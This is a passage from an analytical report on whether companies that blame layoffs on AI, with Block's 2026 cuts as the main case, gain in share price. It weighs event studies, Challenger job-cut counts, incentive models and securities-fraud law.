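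The studies don't show that a company could add about 0.6% to its share price by citing efficiency instead of weak demand. Companies that cite weak demand usually do have weak demand, and investors would mark their shares down whatever reason they gave. The difference between the two groups in the table therefore combines the effect of the explanation with the effect of the company's real condition.

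Another problem is that most researchers take the reasons for layoffs from newspaper articles. Capelle-Blancard and Couderc point out that a journalist who has already seen the shares fall may be more inclined to describe the cuts as defensive. The falling price would then influence the recorded reason, rather than the reverse.

Even if the stated reason for a layoff is true, it does little to predict how any one company's shares will react. Farber and Hallock found that the reason, the decade and the closeness of other company announcements together explained only about 1% of the variation in returns. Their nearest category to Block's layoffs is a reorganisation announced in the 1990s close to other company news. Their estimates imply an average gain of about 0.45% for that category, and Block's gain was nearly 40 times as large.

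Some of the older patterns would have counted against Block. In the pooled studies, companies that announced a financial charge along with their layoffs did about two percentage points worse than others, and Block announced a charge of up to $500 million. Capelle-Blancard and Couderc also cite evidence that investors react worse when a company's shares have been falling for some time, because they are then less likely to believe that it is seeking efficiency. Block's shares had lost 76% in five years. Investors bought anyway, which suggests that they paid more attention to the profit forecast.

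Abraham and Kim found that shares also fell at companies that promised not to lay people off, which is hard to explain if investors simply reward or punish layoffs. The samples were small, with 13 such companies in 1993 and 1994 and 63 over the 1990s. Perhaps investors disliked losing the option to cut costs later, or suspected that a company would make such a promise only if its employees were already worried.

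### The Goldman Sachs analysis of December 2025

Two months before Block's announcement, analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs found that companies no longer gained the usual advantage from giving a benign reason for layoffs. Clifford (2025), in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*, reports that the analysts linked recent layoff announcements to companies' earnings reports and share prices. Most of the recent increase in layoffs came from companies that gave benign reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation and new technology, but their shares still fell by an average of 2%. Shares of companies that cited restructuring fell further.

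A 2% fall is about six times the average in Farber and Hallock's data. Clifford doesn't say how many companies the analysts studied or over how many days they measured the fall, so it is hard to judge how reliable the figure is. If the returns varied as much as three-day returns did in the 1990s, with a standard deviation of 5.3%, about 30 companies would be enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

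Goldman's analysts thought investors didn't believe the companies' reasons for the layoffs. The companies announcing layoffs had faster growth in capital spending, debt and interest costs that year than others in the same industries, and slower growth in profit. The analysts suggested that the cuts might really have been meant to offset higher interest payments and falling profitability.

Investors would then have been treating these layoffs as reactive despite the companies' explanations. This fits the older research better than it might seem, because those studies could not separate a company's stated reason from its financial health. Most companies that cited reorganisation in the 1990s may have been healthy. If companies with weak profits now give the same reason, investors can no longer use it to identify healthy ones.

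The same figures can be read in other ways. Clifford's account doesn't separate AI from other kinds of automation, or from restructuring in general. A company may also have high capital spending and debt because it is buying chips and building data centres. AI would then be part of the reason for the layoffs, but as an expense rather than a replacement for staff. Investors could believe such a company and still sell its shares because they doubt that the spending will pay off.

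The analysis also can't show whether the layoffs themselves lowered the share prices. Companies with slowing profits and rising debt tend to publish disappointing results, and if they announced job cuts at about the same time, the results caused some of the 2% fall.

Lichtenberg (2025), in *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs*, reported at the start of December that Goldman's economists considered AI's role in current layoffs modest and unproven across the wider economy. Investors who agreed had good reason to be suspicious of a company that gave automation as its main explanation for layoffs.

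Unlike the companies Goldman described, Block had accelerating growth and had just raised its profit forecast. Goldman's result is compatible with the jump in Block's stock because investors may have ignored the stated reason for the layoffs in both cases and looked at profits instead.

### CNBC's count of May 2026

Briefs, a business newsletter, reports that the news channel CNBC later followed 23 S&P 500 companies that had explicitly tied job cuts to AI. On 15 May 2026, 13 of them were trading lower than on the day they announced the cuts, and those 13 had fallen by about 25% on average.

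Thirteen of the 23 shares fell, which is weak evidence that investors dislike such layoffs. If each share were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 13 would fall about a third of the time.

The 25% figure averages only the companies whose shares fell, so it had to be a loss, whatever investors thought of the layoffs. It overstates the average loss for all 23 companies because it leaves out the ten whose shares did not fall. If those ten had gained 10% on average, the average for all 23 would be a loss of about 10%, and if they had gained 32.5%, it would be zero.

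We can estimate what the average loss among the shares that fell would be if the layoffs had no effect. A share that moves by 2% a day for unrelated reasons will typically end up about 22% above or below its starting point after six months, because random daily moves add up with the square root of the number of trading days (2% × √126). The shares that happened to fall would be down by about 18% on average, or 27% with daily moves of 3%. CNBC's 25% lies between these two figures, so ordinary share price movements could account for all of it.

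The count also gives equal weight to stock moves measured over very different periods. Salesforce's stock had eight months to fall after the company announced its cuts in September 2025, while Nike's had only about four. The stock of a company that announced layoffs in early May would have had a week or two.

CNBC's figures compare each company's share price with its own earlier price, without adjusting for the market. Briefs notes that the market had been reaching record highs, so adjusting for it would make the layoffs look worse. Some of the ten companies whose shares had not fallen probably still did worse than the index.

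Adjusting for the industry could easily have the opposite effect, at least for software companies. Salesforce's shares had lost about 32% since September, but the main software fund had lost about 22% in the first two months of 2026 alone. If the fund was otherwise flat over that period, Salesforce trailed its industry by only about 13% (0.68 ÷ 0.78 = 0.87).

Share price falls after AI layoffs are hard to interpret, because the companies that say AI has replaced some of their staff are often those whose customers might replace them with AI. Fiverr runs an online marketplace for freelance work such as writing and design, much of which a customer can now ask a chatbot to do. It laid off 30% of its staff to become an "AI-first" company, and its shares later fell 54%, according to Briefs. AI may well have caused much of that fall by threatening Fiverr's sales, in which case the shares would have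 dropped even without the layoffs.

Fiverr is not in the S&P 500, so either CNBC's 23 companies were not all in the index, or Briefs added Fiverr as an example from outside the count.

### Why shares can rise at first and fall later

A stock can jump the day after an announcement and still be down several months later, because the later price also reflects everything investors learned after that day about the company, its industry and the economy.

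Suppose investors think layoffs will make a software company 10% more valuable, and its shares rise from $100 to $110. Over the next six months, fear of AI competition then lowers all software share prices by 30%.

| Invented example | With the layoffs | Without the layoffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the announcement | $100 | $100 |
| The next day | $110 | $100 |
| Six months later | $77 | $70 |

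CNBC would count this company as a loser because its stock is down 23%, even though its shareholders are 10% better off than they would have been without the layoffs. An event study of the days around the announcement would capture the 10% gain but not what came later.

The starting price can also change the result. If a share jumps 15% the day after an announcement and then gradually falls 10%, it is still 3.5% above its price before the announcement (1.15 × 0.90 = 1.035), but 10% below its close after the jump. Many companies announce layoffs in the evening, as Block did, so it matters whether the measurement begins before or after the first reaction.

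A later fall can also mean that investors were wrong at first. They may have believed in savings that never came, or failed to foresee that customers would leave when service got worse. The share price doesn't show whether investors made such a mistake or the whole industry fell for an unrelated reason, but the company's later results can help.

Chen, Mehrotra and colleagues (2001) found the opposite pattern in *Layoffs, shareholders' wealth, and corporate performance*. Shares fell on average when companies announced layoffs, but share performance and earnings then improved significantly, and profit margins rose. The companies' total employment did not fall over the following three years, so they must have hired people during the layoffs or soon afterwards. A company that replaces expensive or unsuitable staff this way could raise its profits without shrinking.

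The layoffs may not have caused the improvement Chen and colleagues found. The companies had been doing badly beforehand, and companies in an unusually bad patch often recover somewhat whether or not they cut jobs. Cascio, Young and Morris (1997), in *Financial consequences of employment-change decisions in major US corporations*, partly dealt with this problem by comparing companies with others in their own industries. They examined 5,479 changes in employment at S&P 500 companies between 1980 and 1994. Companies that only cut jobs did not earn significantly higher returns than their industry average. Those that also restructured their assets did better, both in profitability and in share returns.

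That last result gives some support to Dorsey's claim that Block was rebuilding itself and not just shrinking. But the comparison is loose, because restructuring assets means selling or closing businesses and buying others, not reorganising the remaining staff around AI.

### Why Block and other big winners mislead

Before Block, the best-known example of layoffs followed by a large rise in share price was probably Meta, the owner of Facebook, which cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022. Recruiting News Network's *Do Layoffs Pay Off?* reports that Meta's shares had risen by close to 80% by late February 2023 and calls the company the "poster child" for the view that investors reward job cuts. It also reports that investors welcomed a promise of a "year of efficiency" from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who didn't need to mention AI to get that response.

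Robinhood, a share-trading app, is an even better comparison with Block because its jump also came in a single day. Eshghi and Astvansh (2023) describe how the company blamed a round of layoffs in 2022 on inflation and the collapse in cryptocurrency prices. Investors usually punish layoffs made for reactive reasons like these, but Robinhood's shares rose 15% the day after the announcement, only slightly less than Block's rose after it cited AI.

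Journalists quote share-price changes for different companies over periods ranging from one day to eight months. To make them comparable, the table below divides each change by the ordinary swing over a period of that length, assuming that every share moves by 3% a day for unrelated reasons. The number of trading days is approximate except for the two one-day changes.

| Company and date of layoffs | Change in share price | Trading days | Ordinary swing | Change ÷ swing |
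| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block, February 2026 | +17% | 1 | 3% | +5.7 |
| Robinhood, 2022 | +15% | 1 | 3% | +5.0 |
| Meta, November 2022 | +80% | 70 | 25% | +3.2 |
| Nike, January 2026 | −35% | 80 | 27% | −1.3 |
| Salesforce, September 2025 | −32% | 175 | 40% | −0.8 |

Only Block's figure excludes the movement of the overall market. Assuming the same daily swings for every company is also crude, since Robinhood's shares are normally much more volatile than Nike's. But the table shows that the falls at Nike and Salesforce, which look larger than Block's rise, are much less unusual given how long they took. Block's and Robinhood's gains are too large to be ordinary daily movements, so investors must have been reacting to something they learned that day.

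Nike's layoff may also have had little to do with the later fall in its shares. The company cut nearly 800 jobs at its American distribution centres, citing automation. That is a small cut for a company with tens of thousands of employees, and it can hardly have been the main reason the shares lost a third of their value. Investors presumably cared far more about Nike's sales.

Some stocks would rise sharply after layoff announcements even if investors were indifferent to layoffs. If three-day returns average zero and have the same spread as in the 1990s, the best-performing stock out of 100 announcements should gain about 13% by chance. Extreme returns are more common in practice than in this calculation. The worst of the 100 should lose about as much, but a fall after layoffs is less surprising, and other chief executives are less likely to want to copy that company.

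One outlier can also distort an average. If 22 companies' shares each fell 0.8% after the companies blamed AI for layoffs and Block's rose 17.2%, the average for all 23 would be almost zero. That could suggest that investors didn't care about such layoffs, even though every stock but Block's had fallen. Block's gain alone could suggest that investors loved them. The median, the return of the company in the middle of the ranking, would still be −0.8%.

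Even if investors do reward layoffs, AI might not be the reason. Wang (2023), in a bachelor's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, examined 55 American technology companies that announced layoffs between March 2022 and February 2023 and found positive abnormal returns. A student thesis covering one industry in one year is weak evidence, and many of the announcements must have fallen close together. But if investors welcomed technology layoffs before executives commonly credited AI for them, a similar reaction in 2026 could reflect the same approval of lower costs.

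### What a proper test would need

No academic event study appears to have examined AI-attributed layoffs as a separate group yet. Researchers would need to compare them with other efficiency layoffs from the same period, and preferably the same industries, because a comparison with all layoffs would mostly repeat the old finding that investors prefer efficiency cuts to cuts caused by weak demand.

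Researchers would also need many cases. With a standard deviation of 5.3%, if blaming AI added one percentage point to a company's three-day return, they would need about 225 AI-attributed layoffs and 225 others to distinguish a difference of that size from chance. With only 23 in each group, the difference would have to exceed about three points. The average reaction to layoffs has historically been a fraction of one point, so a study that small would probably miss any realistic effect of blaming AI. It might also find a false effect if Block were in the sample.

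Excluding layoffs announced close to quarterly results would remove the biggest source of confusion, but also many of the cases. This and several other filters cut Bordeman and colleagues' sample from 2,367 announcements to 676. The remaining layoffs might also be unusual, because a company that announces job cuts between results may be doing so in an emergency.

Researchers also have no obvious benchmark to subtract from each company's return. Subtracting the market's return leaves in the fall in software shares, as CNBC's figures do. Subtracting the industry's return removes that fall, but may also remove part of the reaction to the layoffs, because investors often treat one company's cuts as news about its rivals. Bordeman and colleagues found that when the announcing company's shares rose, competitors that spent money on research and development gained 1.15% over the same three days.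 If investors thought one firm's AI-attributed layoffs showed that its rivals could save money in the same way, the whole industry would rise, and a comparison within the industry would show little or no reward.

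## Why a firm may gain by naming AI, and whether more firms do

An executive who watched Block's shares jump could copy the job cuts, the explanation for them, or both. Cutting jobs pays if the company saves more in wages than it loses in output, whatever it tells the public. Naming AI brings a separate gain only if investors value the company more highly than they would if it gave another reason for the same cuts, and AI washing depends on that gain.

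### Why companies may cut too many jobs

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, use a mathematical model to show that competition can push companies to replace more workers than is good even for their own profits. In the model, several identical companies sell in one market, and each chooses what fraction of its jobs to automate. Automating a job saves the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI, but each further job is harder to automate than the last. Dismissed workers who don't find equally well-paid work spend less, including on these companies' products.

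All the companies share that loss of sales equally, whichever of them dismissed the workers. A company that automates a job therefore keeps the whole saving and bears only part of the loss. Suppose there are *N* companies, *s* is the saving per automated job, *ℓ* is the spending lost per automated job, and *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder. Then the fraction of jobs to automate is

best for each company alone = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) ÷ *k*

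best for all the companies together = (*s* − *ℓ*) ÷ *k*

with both limited to between 0 and 1. In the paper's illustration, AI costs 30% as much as a worker, workers spend half their income in the sector, and dismissed workers recover 30% of their lost income. At a wage of $100,000, the saving is $70,000 and the lost spending is $35,000. If there are ten companies and *k* is $100,000, each company counts only $3,500 of the lost spending and automates 66.5% of its jobs. They would all do better to stop at 35%. Their profits would then rise by about $6,100 per original job, compared with about $1,200 at 66.5%.

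Foreseeing the problem doesn't help a company, because if it alone held back, it would give up its own savings and still lose sales after its rivals' layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that more competition and better AI both make the problem worse. In their model, universal basic income doesn't change the incentive to automate, and retraining only weakens it. A tax on each automated job would remove the incentive if it equaled the loss the company imposes on its rivals ($31,500 in the example).

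The paper cites Block's layoffs, and Dorsey's prediction that most companies would follow, as evidence that firms are heading this way. But its model assumes that AI really does the work, that every company can see the consequences, and that there are no investors to persuade, so companies would make the same cuts even if the law forbade them to mention AI. The model doesn't cover a company that blames AI when it dismisses surplus staff.

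The model also fits the whole economy better than it fits one industry, because few people spend half their income on a single industry's products. If they spent 1% of it on one industry, the ten companies would automate 69.9% of their jobs when 69.3% would be best for them as a group, and most of the lost spending would have gone to other industries. Block's former employees were never a noticeable share of its customers.

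### Why the explanation itself may pay

A company that has already decided to cut 1,000 jobs can say that sales are weak, that it hired too many people, or that AI now does the work. Investors can't see the true cause, and they have usually reacted less badly to layoffs that companies attributed to efficiency than to those attributed to weak demand. AI is an especially flattering version of the efficiency explanation because executives can hint at further savings without admitting a mistake, as they would if they cited over-hiring.

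Most senior executives receive part of their pay in shares, so they gain personally when the price rises. The rise on 27 February added roughly $550 million to the value of Dorsey's stake in Block. But an owner who intends to keep the shares gains little from a jump that disappears when the next results come out. The temptation to name AI is stronger for an executive who plans to sell soon or whose bonus depends on this year's share price.

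A firm can also add a sentence about AI to a press release with very little effort or risk. A false statement can bring lawsuits and other penalties, but vague wording reduces that risk, and AP's *From Cisco to Block, more companies are pointing to AI* says corporate explanations are often very vague. The chemicals maker Dow, for example, said in January that about 4,500 job cuts were part of a push to "streamline" its operations that included more emphasis on AI and automation, an explanation that would be hard to prove false.

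The most immediate drawback of naming AI is probably how employees react. Andy Challenger is the chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which helps laid-off workers find new jobs and counts announced layoffs. In the July edition of the firm's *Challenger Report* (2026), he said that naming AI "can win over investors while pushing current and prospective employees away". He thought this was why companies had gone from hedging about AI to citing it aggressively. But driving employees away is a reason not to name AI, so the change makes sense only if executives have come to care more about investors' approval than about employees' fears.

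Favourable talk about AI may also reach more people than complaints about it. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) compared posts by ten business and AI figures, such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai, with posts by ten journalists, critics and others who wrote more about harm to workers. Across 96 posts, the first group averaged 3.1 times as much engagement, measured as likes, reposts and quotes, with reposts and quotes weighted more heavily. Bose reports a ratio of 2.7 after adjusting for audience size, but the adjustment is weak because it divides by the logarithm of the number of followers. The first group had 9.3 times as many followers, so it got about a third as much engagement per follower.

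Bose found no significant difference when collecting posts by keyword instead of by account, and a check on Reddit didn't reproduce the gap. The study mostly shows that famous executives have large audiences. Those audiences may help a company that wants its AI explanation received favorably, but Bose didn't measure what investors read or believed.

A firm can have an incentive to name AI even if shares don't rise on average after layoffs attributed to AI. If its shares would have fallen 1% had it blamed weak sales, but stay flat when it blames AI, then naming AI has spared it a 1% fall. Executives may also be thinking of Block's 16.8% jump rather than the average, which they may not know.

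### Misleading investors who expect it

Executives may have reason to try to mislead investors even when investors aren't fooled, as the economist Jeremy Stein showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989). In Stein's model, managers care about today's share price and can raise this year's profit at the expense of later years, for instance by skipping a worthwhile investment. Investors can't see them do this, but know they are tempted to.

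Suppose investors expect every company to inflate its profit by $5 million. If one company honestly reports $100 million, investors assume it earned $95 million and value it accordingly. To avoid being undervalued, its managers inflate the profit too. Investors subtract the right amount from everyone's figures, so they are not deceived, but inflating profit now still reduces the companies' future profit.

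Something similar could happen with layoffs. If investors expect any company with a plausible AI story to tell it, they will take silence to mean that the company has none. Executives might then name AI just to avoid a lower share price. Stein's managers damage their companies, but a misleading statement about AI does little direct harm unless the company also tries to make it look true by cutting more jobs or buying AI tools it doesn't need.

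Real investors are not always as shrewd as those in Stein's model. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied companies that adopted internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. Their shares gained about 74% relative to the market over the ten days around the announcement, and the researchers found no sign that the gain later faded. The gain did not depend on how much business a company did on the internet. After the dot-com crash, Cooper, Rau and other colleagues found that investors rewarded companies for dropping such names, so the label's value evidently depended on market sentiment.

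In a recent case that looks similar, CBS News reported that shares in the shoe maker Allbirds rose about 600% after it announced plans to move from footwear to AI. Allbirds was proposing a new business, not just a new description of the old one, though a shoe company has no obvious advantage in AI. Layoffs probably leave less room for such enthusiasm, because investors can estimate the wages saved and compare them with the company's profit forecast.

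### What the AI label is worth when other companies use it too

An invented example shows how false explanations affect the true ones. Suppose AI is the real reason for 30% of companies' layoffs, and every one of those companies says so. Some fraction *f* of the other 70% also name AI. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an AI explanation is true is

0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × *f*)

Suppose also that investors consider a company worth 10% more if AI really has taken over the work, and worth no more if it hasn't. They know *f* but can't tell which companies are lying.

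| Other companies that name AI | Companies naming AI, out of 100 | Chance that the label is true | Price rise for naming AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 | 100% | 10% |
| Half | 65 | 46% | 4.6% |
| All | 100 | 30% | 3% |

In the last row, investors learn nothing from the companies' statements, since they already knew that 30% of the layoffs were due to AI. But no company wants to be the one that stops naming AI. As long as every company whose layoffs are due to AI says so, investors can be sure that a silent company's layoffs have another cause, and its shares don't rise.

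This hurts the companies that tell the truth, because their shares rise by 3% instead of 10%, while the others gain 3% that they would not have had. The average rise across all 100 companies is 3% in every row, so investors as a group overpay only if they underestimate how many companies are lying. If all the others name AI but investors think only half do, investors will pay 4.6% extra for shares that are worth an average of 3% more.

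Penalties reduce lying only if they are large enough. If falsely naming AI costs a company an average of 4% of its value, lying stops being profitable once about 64% of the companies with other reasons for layoffs do it. The AI explanation is then true 40% of the time and adds 4% to a company's value, which only offsets the penalty. If the average cost is below 3%, every company still has a reason to name AI.

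Investors can rely more on claims that would hurt a company if they proved false. Profit guidance is one such claim, because executives who promise savings that don't exist have to admit it within a few quarters. Lower headcount is credible if it lasts while the business grows, because a company that still needed the people would have to rehire or lose customers. Output per worker also helps, preferably measured in finished work and before the layoffs, because cutting staff automatically raises profit per employee.

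As at Block, none of this shows whether AI or overstaffing led to the cuts unless the company also says which tasks the software took over. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) argues that if a company can't name the work it is redesigning, its plan "looks a lot like plain cost cutting". For example, an insurer could publish how many claims its software settles without human help, and how many it settled that way a year earlier.

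### Job cuts blamed on AI before and after Block

If Block's success tempted other companies to name AI, more of them should have done so after 26 February. The best-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which each month adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. It has listed AI separately since 2023. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, advises caution with the count, partly because it doesn't separate near-term job cuts from later ones. Challenger counts all the cuts announced in a plan, even if they are spread over several years.

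Most of the figures below come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' own reports, from the *October Challenger Report* (2025) and the November *Challenger Report* (2025) through the *Challenger Report August 2026*. The AI count for November 2026 comes from a Chinese financial news report, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). January's count and the combined count for September and October come from subtracting other months from the running totals.

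| Month | Job cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 31,039 | 20% |
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 9% |
| December 2025 | 142 | 0.4% |
| January 2026 | 7,624 | 7% |
| February 2026 | 4,680 | 10% |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April 2026 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June 2026 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July 2026 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August 2026 | 3,462 | 7% |
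| September and October 2026 together | 5,226 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |

The monthly count of job cuts blamed on AI more than tripled in the month after Block's announcement, and AI was the most common reason for job cuts from March to July. Companies blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 160% more than in the same months of 2025. Block may have made up most of the February figure. CFO Dive (2026) names Block among the companies behind the rise in technology layoffs early in the year. If the firm that keeps the count recorded all 4,000 of Block's cuts under AI, the country's other employers together blamed AI for fewer than 700 that month.

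The increase looks smaller over a longer period. Companies blamed AI for an average of about 9,950 cuts a month from October 2025 to February 2026, and about 14,450 a month from March to November. Without October 2025, the earlier average drops to about 4,700, so the size of the increase depends heavily on that month. Large employers were already blaming AI then, well before Block did.

A single company can also greatly change the count. Blumenfeld (2026) says in *Challenger Report* that Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, announced in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Ohio, where the company is based, had 15,790 announced job cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier. This one plan could therefore account for as much as three quarters of November's AI count.

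Part of the growth in AI-attributed job cuts reflects a change in wording. When an employer says new technology was the main reason for layoffs but only alludes to AI, Challenger, Gray & Christmas puts the cuts in a separate category, "Technological Update (possibly AI)". That category held 20,219 job cuts in 2025 and only 12 in the first eight months of 2026. The increase over 2025 is 160% for the AI category alone but about 90% for the two categories combined. Many companies may have begun to name AI where they had previously only hinted at it, which would make their announcements more honest.

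### New job cuts or a new name for old ones

The firm's totals allow a rough test of whether companies were blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. If they were, the number of cuts blamed on other things should have fallen as the number blamed on AI rose.

| Reason given | January 2026 | February 2026 | Monthly average, March to August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 7,624 | 4,680 | 17,312 |
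| Restructuring | 20,044 | 9,146 | 7,410 |
| Market and economic conditions | 28,392 | 10,114 | 11,138 |
| Closings | 12,738 | 10,736 | 11,317 |
| All reasons | 108,435 | 48,307 | 62,195 |

Compared with January, the later months suggest that firms relabelled other cuts as AI cuts. Cuts blamed on restructuring and on the economy each fell by more than 60%, while cuts blamed on closing a shop, unit or department, which are harder to relabel, fell by only 11%. Compared with February, the later months suggest that most of the added AI cuts did not replace cuts blamed on other reasons. Cuts blamed on AI rose by 12,600 a month, while those blamed on restructuring fell by only about 1,700 and those blamed on the economy and on closings rose slightly.

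February is probably the better starting point because January's total was unusually high. But one month is very little evidence, and companies with different problems cut jobs in different months. The totals don't rule out relabelling, but they give little support to the idea that it explains most of the increase.

### Did other executives copy Block?

No executive at another company appears to have publicly cited Block when announcing layoffs. This is weak evidence against copying, since an executive who borrowed Dorsey's explanation to raise the share price would be unlikely to admit it. Other companies gave that explanation before Dorsey did. Besides Dow, AP lists Pinterest, which said in January that it would lay off just under 15% of its staff, and the airline group Lufthansa, which in autumn 2025 cited AI among its reasons for cutting 4,000 jobs by 2030.

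Cisco, which makes networking equipment, is closer to Block in that it announced nearly 4,000 job cuts in May on the same day as record quarterly revenue. But its chief executive, Chuck Robbins, told employees that winning in the AI era would take "focus, urgency, and the discipline to continuously shift investment". With those words he described where Cisco spends its money and didn't claim that AI can do the work of the people it dismissed.

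Companies that announced cuts in March had probably decided on many of them before they heard about Block, because a large layoff usually takes weeks or months to plan. A company can change its explanation in a day, so these companies are more likely to have copied Block's wording than its layoffs. They may also have copied nothing, if their plans and explanations were both finished by then.

A rival explanation is that AI was replacing more work. Andy Challenger said in the March report by Challenger, Gray & Christmas that technology companies were actually replacing roles, because AI can take over coding. The firm also reported that technology was the main industry citing AI when the count peaked in May, as one would expect if coding tools were responsible. Dorsey dated the decisive improvement in those tools to December 2025. Other executives who noticed the same improvement could have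 planned layoffs over the winter and announced them in the spring without paying attention to Block.

Neither explanation fits the months after May very well. The AI count dropped by 91% between May and August, although AI tools did not get worse over the summer and Block's shares did not fall back to their old price. The count fell further, to about 1,300 in October, judging by CFi.CN, which puts November's count at more than 16 times October's. The most likely reason for the drop is that technology companies had finished a wave of layoffs. They announced 38,242 cuts in May and 6,103 in August, so they had fewer cuts to attribute to AI.

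In November, insurers and makers of consumer products joined technology companies in citing AI for layoffs, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), which quotes Andy Challenger saying that AI "was back in a big way". This could mean that AI had become useful for more kinds of work, or that more executives had learned that investors like this explanation. A plan for 2030 must depend partly on what managers expect AI to do by then, which is harder for an outsider to check than what it does now.

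Some companies also cut jobs to pay for AI. Pinterest said it was moving resources to AI-focused roles and products. Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, the money for those jobs was going to AI. So a company that says it cut jobs "because of AI" may be telling the truth and still mislead investors who assume that software is doing the work of the people it cut.

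### How common AI washing is

Few companies have seen much benefit from AI, which is one reason to suspect that AI washing is common. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), the researcher Mark Ma cites an Atlanta Federal Reserve study in which about 90% of executives said that AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies. This suggests that many companies could not honestly say that AI had already replaced large numbers of their staff. It doesn't show that 90% of AI explanations for layoffs are false, because the companies that give them may mostly come from the other 10%.

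Ma and colleagues also studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American public companies over five years, along with thousands of financial reports and millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor. Announcements of AI-related layoffs became more frequent as announcements of AI investments did. The average share-price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero, though Ma mentions Block as one of the exceptions. Some companies began laying people off before they invested in AI, to free up money for it, so those cuts can't have been the result of the new tools already doing the work.

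Managers' optimism about AI had no measurable link to productivity in the study, which is a good reason for investors to give little weight to what managers say about AI. Companies whose employees felt better about AI did tend to be more productive, but employee reviews that mentioned AI were much more negative than reviews in general. Ma concludes that AI layoffs defeat their own purpose, because frightened employees make worse use of the tools.

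That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A company whose AI tools work badly would probably have unhappy employees and low productivity even if it had never laid anyone off. AI investments and AI layoffs may also have risen together only because executives were talking about AI more in both contexts. To show that layoffs lower productivity, the researchers would need to compare companies with equally good tools but different layoffs.

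According to Bose, Altman has acknowledged that technology executives often use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway. Altman knows many of these executives, but he also runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in AI not being blamed for lost jobs.

National employment figures can't show how often AI is the true reason for job cuts. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that labour data don't show AI replacing workers en masse. But the companies in the count blamed AI for about 13,000 job cuts a month in 2026, and American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. Even if every AI explanation were true, the effect would be too small to notice in the national totals.

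Other companies have reasons to hide AI's part in their layoffs. The 12 cuts in the "possibly AI" category are nursing positions at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI software, which under a new contract would require it to meet with union leaders. The hospital called that description misleading. AP also notes that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were cutting thousands of jobs while spending billions on AI, without necessarily linking the two. Some companies exaggerate AI's role and others don't disclose it, so the count of AI layoffs could be too high or too low.

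Suppose, for illustration, that every company that cuts jobs because of AI says so. If the true share of job cuts caused by AI had stayed at 10% after February, AI would have caused only a quarter of the 40% that companies blamed on it in May. If the true share had risen to 30%, AI would have caused three quarters of them. Nobody has measured the true share, and the monthly counts are compatible with both figures.

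Andy Challenger expects companies to word their announcements more carefully as regulations take shape, which would also make the counts less useful for tracking how AI affects jobs.

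## What a false AI explanation can cost a firm

No American regulator or court appears to have penalised a company for falsely blaming layoffs on AI. Fraud law could cover such a statement, and New York already asks employers whether automation contributed to their layoffs, but neither has yet exposed a false explanation.

| Restraint | Who acts | What they must show | Layoff explanations so far |
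| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud law, public enforcement | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A misleading statement that mattered to investors, usually with intent or recklessness | No known case |
| Fraud law, private suits | Investors who bought the shares | The same, plus a loss that the statement caused | No known case |
| New York layoff notices | State labor department | Nothing, as employers answer for themselves | No employer named automation in the first year |
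| Warner–Hawley bill | Federal labor department | Nothing, as employers would report their own figures | Not law |

### When a layoff explanation is fraud

The main federal rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements and misleading half-truths about material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A company doesn't have to announce that business is poor, but *Operational AI Washing* (King, Coleman and Janvier, 2026) argues that once it says AI led to its layoffs, that reason is open to challenge. If the company left out a cash shortage, its explanation could be a half-truth. All three writers are lawyers at Akerman, which advises companies on avoiding such suits, and in May they knew of no decisive federal ruling on the theory.

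Before investors who sue can demand the company's internal documents, they must set out specific facts that point strongly to intent or extreme recklessness. Their lawyers therefore look for clues such as accounts that show no spending on AI, or executives who sold shares at a convenient time. *Operational AI Washing* (King, Roman and Lucien, 2026) suggests that executives respond by showing that they relied on internal forecasts about AI. If those forecasts were sincere but wrong, that is bad management, not fraud. Dorsey could make the same defense, since much of AI's role in Block's layoffs was a bet on what the tools would soon do.

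Courts dismiss claims based on "puffery", which is general optimism that no reasonable investor would rely on, such as calling a company "AI-first". A company that says how many jobs AI replaced, or how much money AI saved, has made a statement that others can prove false. Vague statements are therefore legally safer, although investors would learn more from the figures.

Under a 1995 law, investors can't sue over a company's forecast if it came with meaningful warnings, or if they can't show that the speaker knew it was false. This protection doesn't apply to cases brought by the SEC. *Operational AI Washing* (King, Roman and Janvier, 2026) gives the example of a company that says its automation has reached maturity, so it is cutting 10% of its jobs and expects to save $50 million. Most of the appeals courts that have ruled on such mixed statements would protect the savings forecast but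 not the claim about maturity. The appeals court that covers California may protect neither if the maturity claim is false.

Dorsey's statement that a smaller team could do more is mostly a prediction, while Ahuja's figure of 40% more code per engineer is a factual claim that someone with access to Block's records could check. This difference may be one reason Block's formal notice to the regulator mentioned AI only in its list of risks and the attached letter.

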